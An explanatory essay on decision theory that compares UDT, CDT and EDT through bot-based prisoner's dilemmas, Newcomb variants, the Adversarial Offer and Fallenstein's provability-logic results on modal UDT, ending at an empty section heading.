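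Some readers of drnickbone's post thought these problems should not count towards a ranking, since every theory loses on one of them. One reader made an exception for a version that an agent is particularly likely to meet. That exception could matter a great deal if thousands of copies of one program are already trading shares, because a new copy would lose money even if the market were considered unfair.

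Skalse considers another response, that the XDT agent and its rival face different problems because they know different things about the box when they choose.

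## When do two theories face the same problem?

If a problem contains a copy of a UDT agent, we can test how CDT would do in UDT's place by switching only the agent to CDT, or by switching both the agent and the copy. CDT often does better than UDT in the first case and often does worse in the second.

dankane's example in the 2014 discussion was a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs of the token trade fit it: $200 each if both players give, $100 each if both keep, and $300 for a player who keeps while the other gives. The opponent is a bot that does whatever UDT would do against this bot. A UDT agent works out that the bot's choice will match its own, so giving is worth $200 and keeping is worth $100, and it gives. A CDT agent works out that UDT gives, infers that the bot will give, and keeps its own token for $300.

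We can also build a bot that does whatever CDT would do against it. CDT keeps its token, so this bot always keeps its own, and no opponent can get more than $100 against it.

| Program inside the bot | UDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | $200 | $300 |
| CDT | $100 | $100 |

The CDT agent earns $100 more than the UDT agent if both meet the UDT bot, but $100 less if each meets the bot built from its own theory.

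dankane had first proposed an opponent that always gives, plus an announcement from Omega that this opponent would do whatever UDT would do on hearing the announcement. A reader objected that the problem was incomplete, since nobody had specified what would happen if UDT kept its token. The bot closes that gap. It runs UDT, so it would keep its token too.

### Does "you" include the copy?

dankane put the disagreement into two inequalities. Let B(X) be the bot built from program X, and let U(X, Y) be the amount that X gets when it plays Y.

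- U(X, B(X)) ≤ U(UDT, B(UDT)) for every program X. An agent that meets the bot built from itself makes the same choice as the bot, so it can't get more than $200, and UDT gets $200.
- U(X, B(Y)) ≤ U(CDT, B(Y)) for all programs X and Y. The bot's choice doesn't depend on who is playing against it, and keeping always earns $100 more than giving.

UDT's defenders thought that B(UDT) stands for "a bot that copies you", and that a fair test therefore gives each theory its own bot. dankane replied that the rules of the game specify UDT, not "you". On dankane's account, UDT's optimality theorem holds only if every "you" in a problem refers to whichever theory is being tested.

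One defender pointed out that CDT also seems to go wrong against its own bot. If CDT gave its token, its bot would give too, and the CDT agent would get $200 instead of $100. dankane answered that this bot keeps its token against everyone, so no other program could get $200 from it, and it would be odd if CDT alone could do so just because the opponent contains its code. Since CDT doesn't give its token, assuming that it does lets you prove any payoff.

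That last point would count against every decision theory, because they all have to consider actions that the agent won't take. The dispute is over whether we should also suppose that the copy acts differently.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the bot reads the player. One commenter said that the bot contains a perfect copy of the UDT player's mind, and that it's hard to see how this isn't mind reading. dankane called it a coincidence that the bot's program matches the player's. In dankane's example, UDT's source code is the number 1893463, and the bot runs program 1893463 whoever is playing.

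The answer depends on how the bot got its program. If its maker copies each visitor's program, the bot reads behaviour and UDT's optimality proof applies. If the maker always installs UDT, the bot contains a hard-coded theory and a rival theory can do better. A UDT agent can't tell these cases apart and should give its token in both, but the difference matters to someone choosing a robot's program. Suppose the maker copies the robot's program with probability m and otherwise installs UDT. A UDT robot gets $200 either way. A CDT robot gets $100 if the maker copies it and $300 if not, an average of $300 − $200m. The programmer should therefore install UDT if m is more than 1/2 and CDT if it is less.

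The same commenter suggested that the UDT agent could escape by using some irrelevant detail, such as a memory or the colour of its paint. It could give only if the simulated agent inside the bot has the same colour. dankane conceded this and changed the bot, which now runs UDT with irrelevant experiences drawn at random from UDT's prior. The change works if the agent chooses its policy before it knows its own colour. Suppose it gives on a fraction p of the equally likely colours. The bot then gives with probability p too, and the agent's average payoff is

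$200p² + $300p(1 − p) + $100(1 − p)² = $100 + $100p.

This is highest when p = 1, so the UDT agent always gives and gets $200. A CDT agent again takes $300.

### A few defectors among many UDT agents

The copies can instead be other players. dankane also described a population in which 99% of agents use UDT and 1% use CDT. The agents play one-off prisoner's dilemmas in pairs without knowing who their partner is.

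A UDT agent expects 99% of partners to choose as it does. With the token payoffs, giving is worth 0.99 × $200 = $198. If UDT agents kept their tokens, everyone would keep and get $100, so they give. A CDT agent keeps and averages 0.99 × $300 + 0.01 × $100 = $298. In general, if a share s of the population uses UDT, giving is worth $200s to a UDT agent, and it gives when s is more than 1/2. The CDT agents then average $100 + $200s, $100 more than the UDT agents.

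Nobody in this population predicts anyone or inspects any code, and the same rules apply to every player. dankane concluded that the theorem that UDT is optimal in environments that read behaviour is false.

The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this population, because its proof assigns each policy one expected utility regardless of which program has the policy. Here, keeping is worth $298 to a CDT agent but $100 to a UDT agent, because a UDT agent that considers keeping has to suppose that all the other UDT agents keep too. The copies of UDT in the population play the same role as the copy in the bot.

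Some commenters weren't troubled by the $298. One said that the CDT agents behave like a bot that always defects, and that if they just happen to be there, the UDT agents should treat them like rocks. The UDT agents get nearly twice as much as they would by keeping their tokens, and it doesn't matter to them that a few others free-ride. dankane replied that, by the same reasoning, the UDT agents behave like a bot that always cooperates. A single UDT agent that malfunctioned and kept its token would also get about $298.

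It matters why the defectors are there. The commenter thought that if someone created them after calculating that UDT agents would give, the situation becomes an ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the UDT agents can observe the share of defectors and give only if it is at most 5%. Someone who predicts this policy will stop creating defectors at 5%, because one more would cut each defector's income from $290 to $100. The UDT agents then average $190. If they instead gave whenever giving was better than everyone keeping, the creator could add defectors until they were almost half of the population, and the UDT agents would average little more than $100.

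Anonymity also matters, because if the players could recognise each other's theories, UDT agents would give to each other and keep when facing CDT agents. The UDT agents would then average $199, and the CDT agents would get $100.

Another commenter agreed that the example was good but noted that agents get $100 each in a population of only CDT agents and $200 each in a population of only UDT agents. So CDT is the better program for one newcomer to install, even though UDT is the better one to install in everyone. A participant in the discussion said that people had raised a version of this problem as an open question at a 2013 workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, and had made little progress on it since 2009.

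### Three kinds of equivalence

Skalse tries to say exactly what two agents must have in common to face the same problem, and distinguishes three kinds of equivalence:

- Two situations are physically equivalent if the possible states, the available actions, their consequences and the utilities of the outcomes are the same.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents make the same observations before they choose.
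- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

In Skalse's construction, the contents of the opaque box depend on what a theory called XDT permits. An XDT agent and its rival are in physically and experientially equivalent situations, so if either kind of equivalence is enough, they face the same problem and the rival does better. But if both agents know which theory they follow, they disagree about how much they would get from the opaque box if they took it. If only epistemic equivalence counts, they therefore face different problems, and the rival has not outperformed XDT on the problem XDT faces.

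That defence has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. Skalse compares a CDT agent with an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which picks the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. The EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that the opaque box is full. Both agents see the same boxes and have the same options. But an EDT agent that knows its own theory can predict that it will take one box and infer that the opaque box is probably full, while the CDT agent infers that the box is probably empty. The agents aren't epistemically equivalent, so we can't use the EDT agent's extra money to judge which theory is better. If neither agent can predict its own choice, they may be facing the same problem.

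Read literally, epistemic equivalence is also too strict for ordinary decisions. Suppose one doctor knows she will prescribe an antibiotic and another knows he will wait. They assign different probabilities to the patient getting an antibiotic, so by this definition they face different problems, and neither can make a worse choice than the other.

We could get more useful results from a narrower condition, which requires only that the agents agree about how likely each state is given each action. The two doctors meet it, since both think the same infections are likely whatever they prescribe. Newcomb's problem also meets it, because both agents believe that the box is full with probability 0.99 if they take one box and 0.01 if they take both. This assumes that neither agent is completely certain of its choice, since probabilities conditional on an impossible action are undefined. Skalse's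 construction doesn't meet the condition. Neither does the UDT bot case, because the UDT agent thinks the bot will keep its token if the agent does, while the CDT agent thinks the bot will give its token regardless.

This condition separates problems in which the copy follows the agent from problems in which it doesn't. If we state it for policies instead of actions, it restores the step in UDT's proof that gives each policy a single expected utility. A causal decision theorist will object that this biases the comparison, because it counts two situations as the same even if one agent is looking at a full box and the other at an empty one.

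Skalse also considers the view that XDT chooses correctly even though its rival gets more. We don't call someone irrational for declining a lottery ticket that turns out to win. The comparison isn't exact, because the XDT agent's information logically determines what is in the box. And if the rival's choice is correct too, the right choice depends on which theory you already follow. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the two agents face different problems.

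### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers were arguing about this long before 2014. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem ask those who take two, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about the dispute, quotes its target, Ahmed (2018), as claiming that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He credits Gibbard and Harper with the moral that if a good predictor rewards people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well.

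Lewis then concludes that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral. He imagines a predictor who instead leaves the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. Let a be the probability that the million is there if the agent takes one box, and b the probability if it takes both. EDT recommends one box if a is more than b + 0.001.

- If a is less than b + 0.001, taking one box is irrational by EDT's standards. The predictor therefore rewards people who take one box, which makes a close to 1 and b close to 0, a contradiction.
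- If a is more than b + 0.001, taking both is irrational. The predictor rewards people who take both, which makes a close to 0 and b close to 1, another contradiction.
- If they are equal, neither choice is irrational and he never leaves the million. Both a and b are then close to 0, and Lewis counts this as a contradiction too.

Nobody can knowingly face a predictor who rewards choices that are irrational by EDT's standards, because once he announces the reward, the rewarded choice becomes rational by those standards. Lewis concludes that the argument ends in a standoff, and each side can keep its own view of what the million proves.

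Skalse's construction can leave EDT agents poorer than their rivals, but this is compatible with Lewis's proof. If we build the construction around EDT, the rival that takes the opaque box is also choosing well by EDT's standards, because it knows that its own choice isn't EDT's. Both agents make the choice with the best expected result for them, and the rival is richer because it isn't an EDT agent.

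### Did they have the same opportunities?

Joyce (1999) developed the two-boxers' reply by pointing out that the two agents had different options. The one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and the two-boxer between nothing and $1,000. Taking both boxes paid $1,000 more in each case, but only the two-boxer did it. In *Riches and Rationality*, a causalist called Chloe makes the same complaint to her one-boxing rival Erica, saying the comparison is unfair because "you had more money in front of you".

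Wells supports this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a problem called Bluecomb. An observer looks at the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box every month and gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Blue is richer but leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue. If the predictor uses a brain scan, they get rich because they tend to have some neural property that she rewards.

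The comparison works only if changing the agent's policy would leave the property unchanged. If Blue started taking both boxes, his eyes would still be blue and he would get $1,001,000. But if a one-boxer adopted a policy of taking both, a predictor who reads policies would leave the box empty. Wells would answer that the agent cannot control the contents of the box at the moment of choice. That is true, but UDT evaluates policies, and the contents do depend on the policy.

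Wells doesn't conclude that wealth is never evidence of rationality. It is good evidence if the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed, and Wells uses this condition to turn the argument against EDT. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will buy it and sets a light:

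- The light is on if the box contains the cheque and she predicted that the agent would take it for free.
- The light is off if the box contains the invoice and she predicted a purchase.
- In the other two cases, she tosses a coin to decide.

The agent may look at the light first, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. We assume the predictor is perfect. If an EDT agent sees the light on, buying is evidence that the predictor predicted a purchase, in which case the box must contain the cheque. Buying is therefore worth $3,000, while taking the box for free is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. If it looked, the EDT agent would buy in both cases and lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, it pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes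 the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

Every agent has the same 50% chance of a cheque, so worse opportunities can't explain an EDT agent's losses. This argument doesn't count against UDT, which chooses the best policy. That policy is to look at the light and never buy, because the contents of the box don't depend on the agent's policy and buying always costs $3,000.

Chloe points out to Erica that EDT has a similar weakness when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. An EDT agent that can see what is in the boxes gets no further evidence about them from its choice, so it takes both, and a good predictor will usually have left it only $1,000. A UDT agent that sees the million takes only that box. Erica therefore needs Chloe's excuse in this game, while a UDT agent can still ask why the others aren't rich. Greene (2018) also argues in *Success-First Decision Theories*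 that EDT agents' riches in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise.

Someone on LessWrong proposed testing decision theories by releasing agents into a simulated world full of Omegas, stranded hitchhikers and police interrogations, to see who ends up with the most money. Another reader replied that the ranking would depend on how often each situation came up. The organisers would also have to decide whether the bots change when the entrants do. A further objection is that each theory defines expected value differently, so no measure of performance is neutral between them. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. That seems too pessimistic, at least for the bot, because we can calculate the payoffs once we specify what stays the same when one agent replaces another.

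### Losing money by choice

Getting less than a rival is different from losing money that you could have kept. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, accept that every theory gets less than some other theory in some problem, so they look for a case in which a CDT agent could avoid a loss but chooses to lose money.

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer chooses contains $3 with probability 0.25, so buying loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Buying nothing yields $0, so UDT and EDT both recommend it.

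A CDT agent buys a box:

1. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be its probability that she predicted it would buy neither.
2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁.
3. These add up to 1 + p₀, because p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. At least one of the boxes therefore contains money with probability 1/2 or more.
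4. The agent's purchase can't change what is in the boxes, so it values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and buys it.

As soon as the agent pays, it realises that its box is probably empty. It knew in advance that it would regret the purchase.

Two-boxers usually explain why they end up with less money by saying that the riches were reserved for irrational people. That excuse is much weaker here, because the CDT agent had the same safe option as everyone else. The seller also has a motive to set up this problem, a profit of 25 cents, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives away a million dollars for no obvious reason. A causal decision theorist who expects never to meet Newcomb's predictor might therefore still meet such a seller.

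The buyer could defend itself by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller can't predict, which gains it $0.50 on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin, so an agent can follow CDT and remain predictable. The seller can also empty the boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Even if she is right only 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the box she expects the buyer to leave and make about a cent per sale on average. People are often predictable enough for that. One online rock-paper-scissors bot had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

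A second version of the offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. A CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on the purchase. It can't bind itself to refuse, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

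In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can defend changing its mind after the prediction by saying that it can no longer influence what the predictor does. It loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The agent disagrees with itself only because it treats its present choice differently from its future one.

One of several repairs Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is for the agent to follow on Tuesday whatever policy CDT would have chosen on Monday. It would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but it would still buy a box in the original offer, which involves only one decision. This repair also makes the agent's choice depend on trivial earlier decisions. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The agent takes one box because CDT would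 have committed to that on Thursday, but it might take both if it had not had the peppermint decision to make.

A more promising repair gives the agent a range of probabilities instead of one. The buyer might consider it possible that box 1 is probably empty and also possible that box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the less favourable possibility. It then buys nothing, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. So a theory can avoid this loss without giving up two-boxing, though it has to give up the single set of probabilities that CDT normally uses. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", which limits the claim to the version with a single set of probabilities.

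A defender of CDT could reply that UDT agents also knowingly hand over money, since they pay Omega $100 in counterfactual mugging after the coin lands heads. But before the toss, an outsider who knew the UDT agent's policy would value it at $4,950. The same outsider would value the CDT buyer's policy at −$0.25 from Sunday until the buyer opened the box on Tuesday.

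## What can be proved in a formal model?

In a model built from provability logic, Benja Fallenstein proved that no decision theory is optimal on every fair problem, but that for every fair problem, some version of UDT is optimal. The second result no longer holds when the environment responds to proofs about the agent instead of just running it. Every theory in the model then fails in at least one of two very simple environments.

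The arguments so far have relied on phrases such as "if UDT took the other box" without explaining how an agent works out what would follow. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". In the formal model, the agent works it out by looking for proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used the same logic to study programs that read each other's source code. Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff and Patrick LaVictoire, who co-wrote that paper, then applied the logic to a single agent facing a decision problem.

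### Proofs about programs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. A program's text can be encoded as a number, so PA can prove facts about programs. If a program stops and returns 1, PA can prove this by following the program step by step. Proving that a program never stops is harder, and for some programs that run forever, PA has no such proof.

Provability logic adds an operator, □, to ordinary logic, where □φ means that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that provability has a single, unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge, which other modal logics study. *A primer on provability logic* explains that a formula is a theorem of the logic exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. We can therefore reason about PA directly and ignore the logic's own rules.

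Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. All the results below assume that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. So ¬□⊥ is true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove it.

An agent that reasons about a world containing itself will run into circular definitions. Some have no solution, since no sentence p can be equivalent to its own negation. But if p appears only inside boxes (□, read as "PA proves"), there is always a solution, called a fixed point. For example, p ↔ ¬□p describes a sentence that is true if and only if PA doesn't prove it, and its fixed point is ¬□⊥. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, credits the general theorem to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, who discovered it independently. There is an explicit procedure for finding the solution,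 according to Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*. The solution is unique in the sense that PA proves any two solutions equivalent.

### Agents and universes as formulas

Fallenstein's model has four ingredients:

- An agent is a list of formulas A₁, A₂ and so on, one for each action. A₁ means that the agent takes action 1, and PA proves that exactly one formula on the list is true.
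- A universe is a similar list U₁, U₂ and so on, one for each outcome from best to worst.
- A decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent.
- A decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe, and the universe's formulas may appear in it only inside boxes.

The universe can run the agent, but the agent can only prove things about the universe. If each could run the other, neither would ever finish. Putting a decision theory into a problem gives a circular definition, because the action and the universe depend on each other. The fixed point theorem guarantees that this definition has exactly one solution, so the theory's action and outcome are always well defined.

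Vladimir Slepnev had already written Newcomb's problem as a short program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The program calls the agent twice, once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and once to determine which boxes it takes. Both calls return the same answer, so the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both.

A problem is extensional, or fair, if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. It is provably extensional if PA can prove this. Every problem in which the agent's formulas appear only outside boxes is provably extensional, because the universe depends only on the agent's action. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because its predictor runs the agent. The agents in the model make no observations, but if an "action" stands for a whole policy, the model covers behaviour-reading environments with a perfect predictor.

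### How modal UDT searches

Modal UDT is a version of UDT written in this logic. It chooses an action as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the actions in order. If PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", take that action and stop.
3. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If the search fails for every outcome, take action 1.

The agent has to know when there is no proof of any length, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. But an outsider can calculate what modal UDT does in a given problem without an oracle, using a short, fast program that Fallenstein wrote.

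In Newcomb's problem, the most money on the table is $1,001,000, so the search begins there:

| The agent looks for a proof that | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|
| taking one box gets $1,001,000 | No |
| taking both boxes gets $1,001,000 | No |
| taking one box gets $1,000,000 | Yes |

The agent takes one box. The conditional in the first row, "if I take one box, I get $1,001,000", would be true if the agent didn't take one box, because in logic a conditional with a false first half is true whatever its second half is. PA could therefore prove the conditional by proving that the agent doesn't take one box. But the agent would then find that proof and take one box, so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so it has no such proof. The same reasoning applies to the second row.

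Misleading proofs of this kind are a serious problem for agents that search in other ways. Suppose action 1 pays $5 and action 2 pays $10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 2, it would also prove that taking action 2 pays nothing. The agent might then take the $5, and the proof about its action would be correct.

Slepnev's model, which he developed with Vladimir Nesov, prevents this with a rule called playing chicken with the universe. If the formal system proves that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent takes that action at once. A sound system therefore can't prove that the agent avoids any particular action. The agent then looks for a proof of each action's payoff and picks the action with the highest payoff, so it takes the best action whenever the system can prove which one is best. One reader asked why anyone needed this model when a program that always returns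 "one box" also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that his program works in many universes.

### An evil problem for every theory

drnickbone's argument that every theory loses on some fair problem was informal. Fallenstein turned it into a theorem by building what the literature calls an evil problem for any modal decision theory T. The idea is to compare the agent's action with the one T would take in the same problem, and to give the agent the best outcome only if the two differ.

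Let F(a, b) be the universe in which the best outcome occurs if agents a and b take different actions, and the second-best occurs if they take the same action.

1. Find an agent B that does whatever T would do in the universe F(B, B). T refers to its universe only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem guarantees that B exists.
2. Let the evil problem be F(a, B), where a is the slot for the actual agent. B stays the same whoever is in the slot.
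3. The slot is outside all boxes, so the problem is provably extensional.
4. Put T in the slot. Its action A must satisfy the condition that A is what T does in F(A, B). By step 1, B satisfies this condition, and the solution is unique, so T does what B does.
5. T therefore gets the second-best outcome. A theory that always takes some other action gets the best.

Suppose T is modal UDT and there are two actions. When UDT faces the problem, its action and B's always match, so the best outcome never occurs and the second-best always does. A proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome would therefore also prove that UDT doesn't take action 1, which we have seen PA cannot prove. The same goes for action 2. The search moves on to the second-best outcome, finds a proof that action 1 leads to it, and stops. A program that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

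As in Skalse's problem, UDT couldn't have matched the rival by choosing differently, because B would have returned action 2 as well.

### A version of UDT for every fair problem

Some fair problems defeat modal UDT without containing a copy of it. Suppose action 1 leads to the better of two outcomes if PA is consistent, and action 2 leads to it otherwise. Action 1 is the right choice, but PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that action 1 leads to the better outcome. Working through the formulas shows that modal UDT takes action 2. If we add the consistency of PA (¬□⊥) as an axiom, the first proof it looks for exists, and it takes action 1.

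Fallenstein's second theorem generalises this. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, if it searches for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get. The axiom can be the problem's payoff table, such as "action 1 leads to the second-best outcome and action 2 leads to the best". Let j be the best outcome in the table, and let i be the first action that leads to it.

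1. PA + φ proves "if I take action i, I get outcome j", because the table contains this entry and the problem is provably extensional.
2. The search therefore stops when it reaches this action and outcome, or earlier.
3. Wherever it stops, the agent takes the action in the proof and gets the outcome in the proof, because everything PA + φ proves is true.
4. The search starts from the best outcomes, so this outcome is at least as good as j. No agent can get anything better than j, so UDT is optimal.

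This theorem may look like cheating, because the agent gets the answer from an axiom that contains the payoff table. A programmer who knew the table could write a program that always takes action i.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* partly answers this objection. Following a suggestion by Paul Christiano, it compares modal UDT with an arbitrary rival in the model. If PA + φ proves which action the rival takes in a provably extensional problem and which outcome it gets, then PA + φ also proves that UDT would get the same outcome by taking the same action. UDT's search eventually reaches this pair unless it has already found something at least as good, so UDT does at least as well as the rival. UDT therefore needs only enough axioms to work out the rival's action and outcome, rather than the whole table.

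Fallenstein and Herreshoff found that φ needn't mention the problem at all. Consider a sequence of stronger and stronger axioms:

- PA is consistent (¬□⊥).
- PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency (¬□□⊥).
- PA doesn't prove that it proves its own inconsistency (¬□□□⊥), and so on.

All of these axioms are true. For any formula in the logic without free letters, adding some axiom in the sequence lets PA prove either the formula or its negation. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* first described this as an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note traces the proof to Boolos. Each entry in a payoff table is a formula without free letters, so a strong enough consistency axiom lets UDT work out the table for itself. Fallenstein also checked that the optimality result should hold for the version of modal UDT that plays chicken.

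The consistency axioms make the theorem much more useful because once an axiom is strong enough for a problem, every later axiom in the sequence is too. So for any finite list of provably extensional problems, a single UDT agent with a strong enough axiom is optimal on every problem in the list. By contrast, a program that always takes action 2 is optimal only on problems where action 2 is best.

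### Solving the evil problem

For example, in the evil problem for modal UDT, PA alone can't prove that PA-based UDT takes action 1. UDT takes that action because certain proofs don't exist, and PA can't prove that they don't exist, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything.

The second axiom in the sequence, ¬□□⊥, is enough. Suppose PA-based UDT took action 2:

1. It would do so only because PA proved that it doesn't take action 2. PA would therefore prove that it takes action 1.
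2. PA could also confirm that the proof in step 1 exists. With that proof available, the only way UDT could take action 1 is by first finding a proof that it doesn't take action 1.
3. PA would therefore prove that it proves both that UDT takes action 1 and that it doesn't. In other words, PA would prove its own inconsistency.

The axiom ¬□□⊥ rules this out, so PA with this axiom proves that PA-based UDT takes action 1. A UDT agent with the axiom can therefore prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and it takes action 2.

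The two theorems don't contradict each other, because adding the axiom to UDT produces a different theory, which has its own evil problem. On that problem, an agent using the new theory takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while a UDT agent with a still stronger axiom gets the best. For every provably extensional problem, some UDT agent is optimal, but no UDT agent is optimal on all of them, and every theory loses on some problem. UDT's optimality in behaviour-reading environments was limited in the same way, except that it depended on the choice of prior rather than the choice of axiom.

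The result about rivals doesn't let UDT escape its own evil problem. To apply it, UDT would have to prove that the program that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome. That requires a proof that UDT itself takes action 1, and so doesn't take action 2. UDT would treat this as a proof that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and would take action 2. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound set of axioms can't yield it.

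### Does the rival win by thinking longer?

Christiano thought agents might avoid the evil problems if they could randomise in a way the universe can't observe. Fallenstein replied that drnickbone's ten-box problem already covers this case, because it puts the prize in the box that an agent following the theory is least likely to choose.

Christiano didn't think the reply showed that UDT chooses badly. To beat UDT, the rival has to work out what UDT will do, so it must think longer than UDT does. Nobody should expect a UDT agent with ten years to think to match a CDT agent with eleven. The UDT agent could do just as well if someone told it what the CDT agent had decided. On this reading, the problem contains a calculation that is slightly too hard for UDT, and the rival wins because it knows the answer.

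The theorems partly support him. Modal agents have no time limits, but a UDT agent with stronger axioms can prove things that a weaker one can't, which is how it wins the weaker agent's evil problem. But the explanation doesn't fit every rival. The program that always takes action 2 does no reasoning, so whoever chose it for this problem must have either predicted UDT or been lucky.

Christiano also noticed a case in which being told the rival's decision doesn't help. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates a UDT agent that someone has told that CDT takes both boxes. Let p be the probability that UDT takes one box after hearing this. The opaque box is then full with probability p. If the real agent randomises separately from the simulated one, a UDT agent with the same information gets an average of

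$1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000 + $999,000p.

This is highest when p = 1, so the UDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. The UDT agent knows what the CDT agent does, but so does its simulated copy. If the UDT agent imitated the CDT agent, the copy would too, and the box would be empty. So Christiano's explanation works when the problem contains a weaker version of the agent, but not when it contains a copy with all the same information.

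### When the universe looks for proofs

In every problem so far, the universe has only run the agent. It can also respond to what PA proves about the agent, in which case two agents that act alike may get different outcomes.

Suppose a universe pays an agent if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent presses a button. One agent always presses it. Another asks a halting oracle whether PA contains a contradiction, and presses the button if the answer is no. Both agents press the button, but PA can prove this only about the first, because proving it about the second would amount to proving PA's own consistency. Only the first agent gets paid, although both have the same policy, so the payment depends on the agent's source code.

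Fallenstein found a universe of this kind in which modal UDT does worse than a program that doesn't reason. Action 2 always leads to the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, and to the best outcome otherwise. A program that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. PA-based UDT takes action 2, because PA proves that if UDT takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't. PA therefore proves that taking action 1 would lead UDT to the worst outcome.

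Adding the axiom ¬□⊥ solves this problem, and UDT then takes action 1. But if the universe also uses the stronger axioms when it searches for proofs about the agent, UDT takes action 2 again.

LaVictoire and Herreshoff worked out an example that no choice of axioms can solve. It consists of two universes, each with a good outcome and a bad one:

- In the first, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it presses the button.
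- In the second, it gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it doesn't press the button.

A program that always presses succeeds in the first universe, and a program that never presses succeeds in the second. No modal decision theory succeeds in both:

1. Suppose a theory T succeeds in both. Then PA proves that T presses in the first universe and that it doesn't press in the second.
2. T's only information about its universe comes from inside boxes. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every box would be true and T would do the same thing in both universes. PA can prove this.
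3. From steps 1 and 2, PA can prove that it is consistent, because it proves that T does different things in the two universes.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent. It isn't, so no such T exists.

Modal UDT fails in one of the two universes. Suppose pressing the button is action 1. In the first universe, UDT presses, PA proves that it does, and the agent gets the good outcome. In the second, UDT doesn't press, which is the behaviour that universe is meant to reward, but PA can't prove that it doesn't press, so the agent gets the bad outcome.

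This obstacle is worse than the evil problems in one respect, because the same two universes defeat every modal theory, including UDT with any of the extra axioms. Each evil problem targets a particular theory, and a stronger version of UDT can solve it. The two $1000 offers have a similar effect to the button universes, but they rely on a list of favoured theories. The button universes reward an action, provided that PA can prove the agent takes it.

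### What the model leaves out

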